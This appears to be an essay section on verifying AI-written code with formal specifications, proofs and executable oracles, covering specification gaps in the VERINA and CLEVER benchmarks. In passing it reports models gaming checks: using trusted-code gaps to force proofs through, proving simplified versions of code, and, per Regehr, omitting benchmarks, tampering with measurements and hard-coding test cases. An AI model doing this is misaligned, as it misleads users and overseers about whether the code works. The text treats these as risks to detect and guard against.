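Interest in formal specifications has revived because passing tests is weak evidence of correctness and agents now produce more code than people can read. Language models can write both programs and proofs, and a proof checker can verify the proofs, so people don't have to trust the model. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* argues that benchmarks should therefore require proofs. A proof of correctness covers every input, and if the program is wrong, a proof that it violates the specification can supply an input on which it fails.

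This combination is close to the old idea of synthesis. It also has the old problem of incomplete specifications, except that now a language model may have written the specification as well as the program.

#### Testing the specification

In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) looked for such gaps in AutoCLRS, a library of verified algorithms that AI agents had written from a standard textbook. Each test is a small theorem about one example. For a sorting routine, it might state that the result for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. The prover has to derive this from the specification alone. If the specification also allows [1, 2, 3, 10], the proof fails, and the failure points to the missing condition.

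Such proofs are slow to construct in Lean, a proof assistant that many of the new benchmarks use. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, therefore replaced the proof with random testing. They start from an input i and its intended output o, and check three things:

- **Admissibility:** the precondition allows i.
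- **Soundness:** the postcondition accepts o.
- **Uniqueness:** the postcondition rejects every other output for i.

A computer can't try every wrong output, but finding one that the postcondition accepts is enough to show that the postcondition is too weak. Random outputs rarely satisfy a nontrivial postcondition, so the method instead makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an extra element in a list.

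Feng and Sergey tried this on two leading benchmarks of verified code, VERINA and CLEVER. They found underspecification in 13 of 188 VERINA specifications and 18 of 104 CLEVER specifications, about 10% overall. Both benchmark teams acknowledged the faults. People had written these specifications and published them as reference examples, but Feng and Sergey want to use the method on specifications that language models write.

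One of the faulty specifications describes a search for the last position of a value in a sorted list, returning −1 if the value is absent. It sets one condition for results of 0 or more and another for −1. A program can therefore satisfy it by returning −2 for any list, since neither condition applies. The prime-number specification that Gerhart and Yelowitz criticized in 1976 had the same gap, because it defined the meanings of 0 and 1 but didn't rule out 2.

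The uniqueness check gives a false warning when several outputs are acceptable, as with the two layouts of "Who What When". It can also miss faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit of CLEVER by three AI systems that found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of 161 entries. The benchmark's authors accepted every finding. That count isn't limited to underspecification, so the two figures measure different things, but random testing clearly misses many faults that other methods can find.

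#### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its theorem. The theorem can be the wrong one in several ways, even though a user who receives a program with a checked proof may reasonably feel safe.

A faulty definition may make the theorem trivial, or the theorem may describe a different program. For example, verifying Python code in Lean requires translating it, and a model may simplify code that is too complicated and then prove the simpler version correct. The original may still have a bug in the part that the model simplified.

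The proof may also depend on assumptions that the user never agreed to. Some proof assistants let the user mark code as trusted, and the checker can then accept a proof of something false if it relies on that code. A person might add the mark carelessly, but a model pushed to complete a proof may use any gap the checker leaves. Users can reduce these risks by writing the main theorem themselves and running a separate check for extra assumptions.

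Even then, the proof covers only part of the code that runs. In 2026, automated testing of lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs, found two faults. One let a damaged file make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct. The results were otherwise good for verification, since the testing found very few errors.

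### Leaving the model no freedom

John Regehr, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on tools for testing compilers, draws a stricter conclusion in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026). He argues that if a model has the option of doing something badly, nobody can trust it to choose well, so developers should remove as many of those options as they can. He would do this with executable oracles, which are programs such as tests, provers or speed benchmarks that automatically check some aspect of the code.

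A useless program can easily satisfy a single oracle, so Regehr recommends pairing oracles that catch opposite failures. His example is a part of a compiler that works out which bits of a result are certain to be 0 or 1. A version that marks every bit as unknown would pass a check for false results, while one that marks every bit as known would pass a check for missed bits. When Regehr gave Codex one tool that checked for false results and another that measured how much the code could work out, Codex produced better versions than he had seen in any real compiler or in his group's earlier synthesis work.

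Adding strict checks improved the code in this case, contrary to Wilson's guess. This may be because the model was able to write a genuine solution and the two checks together ruled out most alternatives. But this is one researcher's experience with a small and unusually well-defined task. Regehr has also seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, tamper with measurements and write test cases into programs, and he advises developers to watch what a model does and inspect its work afterwards.

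He calls zero freedom "aspirational" and lists qualities he knows no good oracle for, including sound architecture, readable code and much of security. Minsky raises the same problem, citing a C compiler that a team of Anthropic's agents built. It worked surprisingly well, but eventually each improvement broke so much else that the agents could make no further progress.

Regehr's goal is close to the complete requirement that Rich and Waters thought nobody could write, although a developer can add oracles one at a time. Where no oracle exists, the developer still depends on what the model tends to write, which is better than depending on a solver. The model has at least learned from people who preferred readable code, while a solver returns any program that satisfies its formula.
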